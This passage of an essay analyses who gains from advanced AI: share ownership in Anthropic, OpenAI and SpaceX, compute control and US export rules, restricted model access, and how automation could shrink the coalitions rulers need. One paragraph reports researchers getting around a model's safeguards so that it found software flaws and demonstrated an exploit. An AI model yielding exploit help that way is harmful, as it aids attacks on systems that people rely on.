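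Each co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion the day after trading began. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, though the pledge isn't legally binding (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). If they all keep it, about 10 of their 12.5 cents will go to charities, whose beneficiaries could live anywhere.

Voting power at Anthropic is divided differently from ownership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock in the October filing, only one of which the public could buy. Amazon and Google hold a class with no vote on general matters. Zinner explains that the co-founders jointly hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. The general vote elects three of the seven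 directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects the other four. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust will take over once enough founders have left.

OpenAI, still private in early December 2026, also has an unusual owner, a non-profit foundation. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held 26% and could appoint the board, while investors and employees other than Microsoft held 47%, according to ForkLog. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese company SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the foundation and Microsoft bought no more shares, that round would have cut their stakes to about 22.5% and 23.5%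 respectively.

A foundation can hold a large stake for the public's benefit long before the public receives much from it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of the value of its holding at the end of that year. It had held the restructured stake for only two months, and shares in a private company are hard to sell, so its later grants will be a better measure of how much the public benefits.

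Elon Musk has both a large share of SpaceX's profits and nearly complete control of the company. He owned about 42% of its equity in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). By the May filing he held 85.1% of the votes. His control comes from a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect most of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He owns 93.6% of that class, investingLive (2026) reports. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but a much smaller share of the equity.

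Ordinary shareholders in these companies have a claim on profits but almost no say in what the companies do with their AI. In the positional view, owning capital and controlling computing power are separate advantages, and a pension saver has only the capital.

### How unequally Americans own shares

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022.

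The people without shares account for less than half of that second figure. If a fraction z of the population owns nothing and the Gini coefficient among everyone else is g, the coefficient for the whole population is

G = z + (1−z) × g

If 42% of people own no shares (z = 0.42) and all shareholders own equal amounts, the Gini coefficient for the whole population (G) would be only 0.42. For G to reach 0.9, the Gini coefficient among shareholders (g) must be about 0.83. Shares are therefore divided more unequally among shareholders than wealth is among all Americans, and a typical shareholder owns very little.

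The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which estimate household wealth, support this. In 2025 the richest 1% of households held about half of all shares and mutual funds outside workplace pensions. The richest tenth held about 87%, and the poorer half about 1%. Even if every household within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.87. Holdings vary within each group, so the real figure must be higher, which makes Trammell and Patel's estimate plausible. Counting workplace pensions would lower the coefficient somewhat, because people in the middle often own shares through them.

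### Why a house is a poor claim on AI income

Many families own a home but few shares, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefiting from automation, because it isn't used to make or run computers, robots or power plants. The very rich might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but they are unlikely to compete for a million ordinary houses around Kansas City.

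Land could become valuable if solar panels and robot factories need enough of it, but most homeowners own little. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The house costs so much more per acre because buyers are also paying for the building, which wears out, and in cities for being close to other people. Part of the value of that closeness comes from jobs, so full automation could reduce it.

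Homes near wealthy owners or popular beaches might still rise in price. A home also lets its owner live rent-free, which would help a lot if they lost their wage. People with a mortgage have less of this protection, because they usually need a wage to make the payments.

### Private companies and stock-market listings

Some of the largest gains from AI went to people who invested before the companies were listed. The venture capital firm Lightspeed led an investment in Anthropic in March 2025, when the company was worth $61.5 billion. At the IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it might still issue. Part of the increase was new money from investors, but early backers still made large gains. Another investment firm, Iconiq, had put in more than $6 billion since 2025 and held a stake worth more than $26 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. People who bought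 at the IPO price of $83 were up 7% at the end of the second day, while those who bought at the first day's close of around $97 had lost about 8%.

Small savers find it hard to invest in private companies, partly because much of these companies' value lies in secret technology. Trammell and Patel explain that large investors, unlike small savers, can pay experts to examine a company before investing. A company that published enough detail to reassure the public might also give away what made it valuable. Large investors will therefore often pay more for the shares than the public would, so the company has less reason to list on a stock exchange.

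Foreign governments can be such investors. Trammell and Patel's example was that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI while an American couldn't do so through an ordinary workplace pension. Small savers can now own part of xAI through SpaceX, which began trading on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). But Gulf funds invested in AI companies before that listing. Anthropic named Qatar's state fund among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, and Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX put money into OpenAI in 2024. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) shows that Singapore's fund has kept its stake in Anthropic.

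Large pension funds can also buy in early on behalf of small savers. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested in the same funding round as Qatar, so Canadian teachers had a stake in Anthropic more than a year before most Americans could buy its shares. Americans with index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, had an indirect stake too, because the funds owned shares in Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon gained $62.9 billion from its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, between January and September 2026.

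Trammell and Patel expect private ownership to keep growing, because if a few people held nearly all wealth, few companies would bother to list on the stock market to raise money from everyone else. The two big listings of 2026 are evidence against this, at least for now. Building data centres takes so much money that even companies with access to the world's richest investors sold shares to the public to raise more. AI companies could stop needing public investors if they came to earn enough to pay for their own expansion.

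Small savers are still at an information disadvantage when a company is publicly listed. Bloomberg Government reports that a shareholder group complained to the US market regulator that SpaceX's filing left out key details about its purchase of xAI, including the departure of xAI's co-founders.

### How much of the profit leaves the United States

Federal Reserve accounts imply that foreign investors held a little under a fifth of US shares in 2025. For Anthropic, the table above shows Amazon, Google, the buyers in the IPO and the other six companies receiving about 37.5 cents of each dollar. If 18% of that belongs to foreigners, a rough estimate is that 7 cents goes abroad. The co-founders' 12.5 cents stay in the United States unless their charities spend the money elsewhere.

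The other 50 cents are harder to trace. Some belong to staff, who mostly live in the United States. The rest belong to venture capital funds, which invest for clients in many countries, and to foreign state funds such as GIC. If foreigners own between a fifth and two-fifths of this half, another 10 to 20 cents go abroad. That brings the foreign total to between 17 and 27 cents and leaves at least 70 cents for owners in the United States.

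The national view is therefore right that most of this American company's profit would go to Americans, but most Americans would receive very little of it. If the poorer half of Americans owned 3% of the American part, three times their share of stocks outside workplace pensions, they would receive about 2 cents of each dollar. Foreigners would receive roughly ten times as much. For people without shares, the main claim on these profits is the federal corporate tax, which takes 21% before shareholders receive anything. How much they benefit from it depends on how the government spends the money.

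### Four people

An American who rents a home and owns no shares receives nothing from AI companies as an owner. They may pay less for services and benefit from public spending, but they could get both benefits even if foreigners owned the companies.

An American with a pension in an index fund owns a small part of nearly every listed AI company. Among American families with a retirement account, the median balance was $87,000 in the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances. If AI raised the value of that balance by half, the family would gain $43,500, which would be useful but couldn't replace a wage for long.

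A Norwegian citizen has a larger stake through the state. Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each of its 5.6 million people. About 70% of it was in shares, all of them foreign, or roughly $250,000 per person. The fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Its rules have largely kept it out of private companies, so it would have missed much of the early rise in the value of AI companies that the Gulf funds could buy into. Norwegians can't sell their part of the fund or leave it to their children, and the government spends only a small fraction of it each year, but they elect that government.

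Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds hold very different amounts per citizen. Qatar's fund holds roughly $500 billion for fewer than half a million citizens, or more than $1 million each. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is larger, but it holds only about $50,000 for each of the country's roughly 19 million citizens. In both countries the rulers decide how much citizens receive.

| Person | Assets behind each claim | Who decides what they receive |
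|---|---|---|
| American renter without shares | None | Congress, through taxes and spending |
| American family with a typical retirement account | $87,000 | The family, within pension rules |
| Norwegian citizen | More than $350,000 | An elected parliament |
| Qatari citizen | More than $1 million | The ruling family |
| Saudi citizen | About $50,000 | The ruling family |

The figures come from different years and include assets unrelated to AI, so they show only rough sizes. Citizenship matters a great deal for Norwegians and Qataris because their states own shares on their behalf, even though neither country is a leader in AI. An American who wants the same exposure has to save for it. Most people living in Qatar are foreigners, who have no such claim however long they have worked there.

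### If competition passes the gains to users

Ownership would matter less if AI companies made little profit. If several companies offer similar models, each has to keep its price close to its costs, and customers receive most of the benefit. Amazon and Google, for example, own much of Anthropic but also sell models that compete with Claude. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that users had received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

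Share prices show that investors expect owners to do better. Anthropic was valued at about $1.1 trillion, more than 140 times its annualised cash flow for the first half of 2026. If competition wiped out Anthropic's future profits, Norwegians and American pension savers would lose money, while the American renter would pay less for AI and lose nothing as an investor.

But competition between AI developers doesn't necessarily eliminate profits elsewhere. If every developer needs chips and electricity that are in short supply, their owners can charge more. Nordhaus's 2% also covers only profits above the normal return on investment. Under full automation, competition could remove those extra profits and still leave owners with nearly all income, because they would no longer have to share the normal return on machines with workers. In the earlier example with perfect substitutes, owners received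 98.5% of income without any monopoly.

Cheap AI also helps people less if their pay falls. Suppose a person earns 100 and spends 30 on things that AI makes free, such as legal advice and software, and 70 on housing, food and energy. If their wage stays the same, they are 30 better off. If it falls to 50, they are 20 short of what they used to spend on housing, food and energy. Someone who owned enough shares could make up the 20 from dividends, provided lower prices hadn't wiped out the profits.

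## Who controls computing power and access to the strongest models

Small shareholders have no say in who may use a company's chips and models, and that decision can matter as much as the profits. A company with the strongest AI can find flaws in a rival's software or discover a drug first, and people without that AI have to compete with those who have it.

Compute is hard to assign to one country because four parties can control the same data centre in different ways. The host government can tax it, inspect it or cut off its electricity. The owner decides who may rent the chips and at what price. The tenant decides what to run on them while the contract lasts. Any government whose law binds the owner or the chip supplier can order the owner to drop a customer or the supplier to withhold the next shipment. All four are American when Google runs its own models in Iowa, but elsewhere they are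 often from different countries.

### Compute by country and company

The research group Epoch AI estimates that about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance was located in the United States in May 2025, and 15% in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

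Only 32 countries host data centres for advanced AI development and more than 150 have none, according to Oxford researchers cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of the AI chips that cloud companies rent to the public. As *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises it, a few countries form a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" can mainly run models that others have built, and a "Compute Desert" can do neither.

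Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25%, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That implies a world total equivalent to around 20 million H100s.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million H100 equivalents. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, which would raise the Chinese total by about a tenth. The 5% and the earlier 15% come from different datasets and dates, so the difference doesn't show that foreigners own most of the chips in China.

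The ranking changes again if we count the compute companies use instead of the chips they own. OpenAI owns very few chips, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, two to three times as much as all Chinese companies owned. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest runs advertising, search and other companies' software.

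A country can host a data centre without having final authority over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. American courts and regulators can give those companies orders wherever the data centres are.

### One data centre in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025, shows how different parties can hold the four kinds of control. They planned one gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Emirati technology company close to the ruling family, would build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it.

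| Kind of control | Who has it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The Emirati authorities | Tax the site, police it or cut its power |
| Ownership of the site | G42 | Expand it and offer capacity to others, within its contracts |
| Use | OpenAI, with Oracle | Choose which models run there and for which customers |
| Law over the chips | The US Commerce Department | Refuse export licences or attach conditions to them |

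The UAE could shut down the AI chips it hosts, but it couldn't replace them without American permission. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the UAE had struggled to persuade American officials to let it have the chips at all, so it could ask for little in return. Leicht thinks host countries should demand access to the best models on the same terms as American customers, which no existing deal promises.

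Neither Emirati nor American citizenship gives a person computing time at this site. An engineer in Abu Dhabi has to pay for a subscription or rent capacity, just as an engineer in Ohio would.

### The American rule on rented chips

Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't import the best Nvidia chips could rent them in other countries. The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

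Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The owner of chips already abroad also needs a licence to start renting them to such a company, so G42 could not switch its capacity to a Chinese tenant without one. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

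"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one site or several linked sites. A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is less than a thousandth of what Chinese companies already own, and far too little to train a frontier model.

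The rule depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its employees' citizenship. A Chinese citizen working for a bank in London can keep using the bank's rented chips, while a Singaporean working in a Chinese company's Singapore office may lose access to rented chips. BIS had taken the same approach to chip sales in May 2026, when it confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

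The new rule favours American companies. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters. If a qualifying American company and a Malaysian company built identical data centres in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier would have to apply for a licence. The exemption is for companies, so an American living in Johor would gain nothing from it.

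Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, could be among the losers. It expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in how the public sees the rule, and BIS may still grant licences, so this estimate is better read as a bad case than as a forecast.

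Since January 2026, the United States has been willing to consider licences for selling Chinese companies Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, one of which caps exported computing power at half of what American customers receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires a list of any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Chinese companies therefore need permission because of their nationality, and whether they get it depends on American policy at the time.

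### Whom the AI companies turn away

AI companies also restrict access themselves. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. A start-up in Berlin can therefore lose access to Claude if a Chinese firm buys it.

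Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute during a dispute over tax or content rules. Customers in those states would then lose access because of something their government did.

Besides refusing some users, a company can limit a model to those it selects. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations received access, and the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* describes the whole group as largely American. For weeks the only known user outside the United States was Britain's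 AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The Financial Times lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries. The organisations it names include NATO, the Korean companies Samsung and SK Telecom, and the Belgium-based financial companies Euroclear and Swift. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

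Importance to others could also explain much of why the first list was so American, since American companies make most of the world's widely used operating systems, browsers and cloud services. But it can't explain all of it, because an attack on Swift, which carries payment messages between banks around the world, would have been as catastrophic in April as in June. American organisations got about eight weeks' head start over foreign ones of similar importance.

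Being American did not qualify a private person to join. Ordinary people benefited only when an organisation with access repaired something they used. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A repair to Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, protects people in Lagos as well as in Ohio. Other benefits are more local. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic has committed up to $15 million to help American state, local and tribal governments defend their systems, which benefits a resident of Texas who never uses the model.

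### A nationality test for users

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government applied a nationality test to individuals. On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees.

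Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. An order aimed at foreigners then led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

It isn't clear that the order kept anything dangerous from foreigners. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, though it also says Commerce Department researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

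American organisations were the first to regain access. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers* describes these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, the government lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity.

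Foreign organisations may lose the access an AI company gives them. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the order was partly a response to SK Telecom getting access to Mythos, because American officials suspected SK Telecom of ties to China.

Leicht calls the episode a red herring for American allies, since they had no less access to Fable 5 than Americans did. But the order would have left Americans connected if Anthropic had known which users were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality. If they start doing so, the next such order could cut off only foreigners, and citizenship would then determine who keeps access to a strong model.

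### Models that stay inside the company

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release such models, and some people in the field want to keep future frontier models for internal use.

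Some gap between internal and public models is normal, because a company has to finish and test a model before selling it. But if the companies never sold their best models, they would decide which problems the strongest AI worked on, even if they still offered outsiders products in science or business. Neither company has adopted such a policy. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

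People would then get access through their jobs. A Korean engineer at Anthropic might use a model that the mayor of San Francisco could not. Some American officials would also have the model, because Anthropic has promised designated government agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The mayor's citizenship would help only indirectly, if those officials used what they learned to protect the public.

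### Whether nationality ever lets anyone in

The table compares access to Anthropic's models for people and organisations in different positions.

| Who | Fable 5, on general sale | Mythos Preview, for selected partners | Models kept internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American with no special position | Yes | No | No |
| JPMorganChase, an American bank | Yes | From April 2026 | No |
| Euroclear, a Belgian financial group | Yes | From June 2026 | No |
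| Korean engineer at Anthropic | Yes, except during the June order | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |
| Company with headquarters in China | No | No | No |

The Chinese company has no access at all because of its nationality. Euroclear, though foreign, has more access than the ordinary American because millions of investors depend on it to settle their trades. Being American got JPMorganChase access sooner, but only because the bank was already important enough for Anthropic to consider.

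For a citizen with no such position, the main benefit of living in the right country is being able to buy what everyone else there can buy. People in countries that American AI companies don't serve lack that benefit, but Belgians and Koreans have it as much as Americans do.

More people can now apply for access on the basis of their profession. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos-class models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and is open to people on any paid plan. A self-employed security tester can now apply for access that only about 200 organisations had in June.

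### Open models, falling prices and a billion users

For most purposes, people don't need the models that companies hold back. More than a billion people use AI, and public versions have quickly followed the restricted ones. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview for selected partners only. The price also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, while eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* gives $10 and $50 for the June models.

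Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At Fable 5's launch price, a job that takes a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output costs $20, about a day and a half's income for an adult in the poorer half of the world. If prices keep falling at that rate, a year later a model of the same ability will do the job for about $1.50. By then, people who can afford something better will have moved on to it. Country still matters because it largely determines income, and so how soon a person can afford each new model.

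Open-weight models are an even stronger counterexample to the positional view. Their makers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and neither the maker nor a government can remotely switch it off. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Programmers can download it even in countries that no American company serves.

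Running an open model is harder than downloading it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model requires at least seven of them, and more than 150 countries have almost none of these chips. Most users will therefore rent access from a company with a data centre, which can turn them away. But many companies can offer the same open model, so no single company can cut a person off from it.

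A delay of some months matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who wants a contract explained loses little by using last spring's model, but a bank can lose a great deal if attackers get a stronger model before it does. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, which is why it gave defenders a head start. Leicht thinks a short delay also matters little in manufacturing as long as new products take two years to leave the factory. But if AI speeds up research and production, companies with the newest model could patent discoveries first and use each one to reach the next.

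The delay could grow. If the November rule slows Moonshot down, everyone who relies on its models, including Americans, will wait longer for the next one. Developers can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Leicht doubts they can rely on this, because it works only while outsiders can use the frontier models. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their best models internal, Moonshot would have much less to learn from, so users of its free models would fall further behind the staff at those two companies.

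## How many people those in power would still need

People who own no AI shares and can't use the strongest models could still do well if a government taxed AI profits and spent the money on them. Governments have often spent money on people they needed as voters, workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If AI took over much of that work, leaders could stay in power with fewer people's help.

### Selectorate theory

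Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, assume that every leader wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules set the size of the winning coalition. In a dictatorship, the coalition is often a few powerful people, such as generals or party bosses.

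Leaders can reward supporters with public or private goods. Public goods, such as the rule of law and national defence, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and contracts for friends, go only to the people a leader chooses.

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend. Spending it all on public goods would give every resident something worth 10. Splitting it among W supporters would give each of them 1,000/W. A ruler who needs 50 supporters can pay each of them 20, so they prefer the cash. A ruler who needs 500 could pay each of them only 2, so they prefer the public goods. The two options are equally good for supporters when W is 100. (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a public good worth 20, which puts the balance at 50.)

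The size of the population doesn't affect this choice. In a country of 10,000 people, a ruler with 50 supporters would still hand out cash, even though the public goods would be worth 100,000 in total, a hundred times as much as the cash.

Real governments provide a mixture of public and private goods. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) allows for diminishing returns by valuing each kind of good at the square root of its amount. If a unit of public goods costs p, and the ruler divides a fixed budget in the way that W supporters like best, public goods get a share of W/(W+p). This leaves out the extra tax revenue that public goods can generate. In the example, 1,000 buys 10 units, so p is 100.

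| Supporters the ruler needs (W) | Cash for each supporter | Public goods for each resident | All-or-nothing choice | Public goods' share of a mixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | Cash | 9% |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | Cash | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | Either | 50% |
| 500 | 2 | 10 | Public goods | 83% |

If W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, fell from 500 to 50, public goods would drop from 83% of the budget to 33%. But AI might also make the budget bigger, so people could lose nearly all their influence and still get better services. A ruler with 10,000 to spend who needed 50 supporters would put about 3,330 into public goods, four times as much as a ruler with 1,000 to spend who needed 500.

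The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal. A challenger can offer them the whole budget this year, but once in office will need only W of the S people in the selectorate. Anyone who switches sides therefore has only a W/S chance of sharing in later rewards. If all rewards are private, and supporters value a reward next year at a fraction d of the same reward now, the ruler has to pay out this share of the budget:

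(1−d) / (1−d×W/S)

With d at 0.9 and a selectorate of 100, a ruler who needs 90 supporters must pay out 53% of the 1,000, or about 5.8 each, and keeps 474. A ruler who needs only 10 pays out 11%, or 11 each, and keeps 890. The ruler and the ten who keep their places would therefore all gain from dropping the other eighty. A smaller cut, to 50 supporters, would give each only 3.6, so even those who kept their places would have a reason to resist.

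### Whose work keeps a ruler in power

Rulers haven't been free to make such cuts because they needed the people affected. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, even dictators depend on supporters who run the state and prevent uprisings, and who can abandon a leader they dislike. AI could replace many of them. Drones could do the work of soldiers, surveillance software could do the work of police officers, and AI agents could do the work of tax inspectors and clerks. If robots and AI also ran the economy, a ruler would no longer need workers to produce the wealth that pays for the state.

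Automation would affect dictatorships and democracies differently. A dictator's coalition consists largely of people whose work the dictator needs, so automating that work shrinks the coalition directly. In a democracy, replacing soldiers with drones doesn't change how many votes a candidate needs to win. Automation would shrink the coalition there only if elections stopped deciding important questions, or if a leader could ignore the result. A leader who ignores an election today needs officials, judges and soldiers to cooperate, and each of them can refuse.

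The evidence for the theory also has a problem. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and found that large coalitions were associated with more public spending, better health and greater freedom. They estimated coalition size from standard democracy scores, so the two measures were closely correlated (0.8). Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, show that the book's statistical method attributed everything the two measures had in common to coalition size. When they controlled for democracy properly, 28 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and another five reversed, so that larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending, for example. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times the corrected figure.

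Democracies may therefore treat people better for reasons other than the number of supporters a leader needs, such as a free press or long-standing habits. If so, a country that kept those things might continue to look after people even if its leaders no longer needed their help. We can't tell from the data whether this is so, partly because the measure of coalition size was crude. The arithmetic shows what a ruler who cares only about staying in office would do, but how many rulers are like that is less certain.

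### Why elites gave people the vote

For nearly all of recorded history, elites held power without the consent of most people. In *Is democracy a fad*, Garfinkel (2021) asks whether the recent spread of democracy will last or automation could reverse it. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years, but early states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger neighbours. Given the history Garfinkel describes, no sensible person a thousand years ago would have predicted today's democracies. Something must have changed to make elites share power, and AI might reverse that change.

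*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the main explanations. One is that rulers needed mass armies, and it was easier to ask millions of people to risk their lives if they had political rights. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also cost money, and people who paid higher taxes demanded a vote in return. Another explanation is that industry came to depend on educated workers, which gave them bargaining power and made public schooling attractive to the rich. A weakness of this explanation, von Knebel notes, is that schooling took decades to produce benefits, and any single factory owner got only a small part of them.

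Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. An elite facing unrest can promise people money, but it has no reason to keep paying once the unrest ends. People know this, so the promise doesn't calm them. The vote is more convincing because it gives them a way to demand money after the unrest is over. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

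Von Knebel doubts that fear was the main cause, because countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because their argument concerns riots and strikes as much as armed uprisings, and a general strike can ruin factory owners even if the strikers have no guns. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object more convincingly that an elite can buy off some of the poor instead of giving all of them the vote.

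A last explanation is that rich people have less to fear from democracy when the gap between rich and poor is small, since voters will ask for less redistribution. They also have less to fear when they can move their capital abroad to escape high taxes.

| Why elites shared power | What happens to this reason if AI can do the work |
|---|---|
| They needed mass armies | It mostly disappears as weapons become autonomous |
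| They needed taxes from ordinary people | It disappears for people who no longer earn a taxable wage |
| They needed educated workers | It disappears under full automation |
| They feared strikes | It disappears under full automation |
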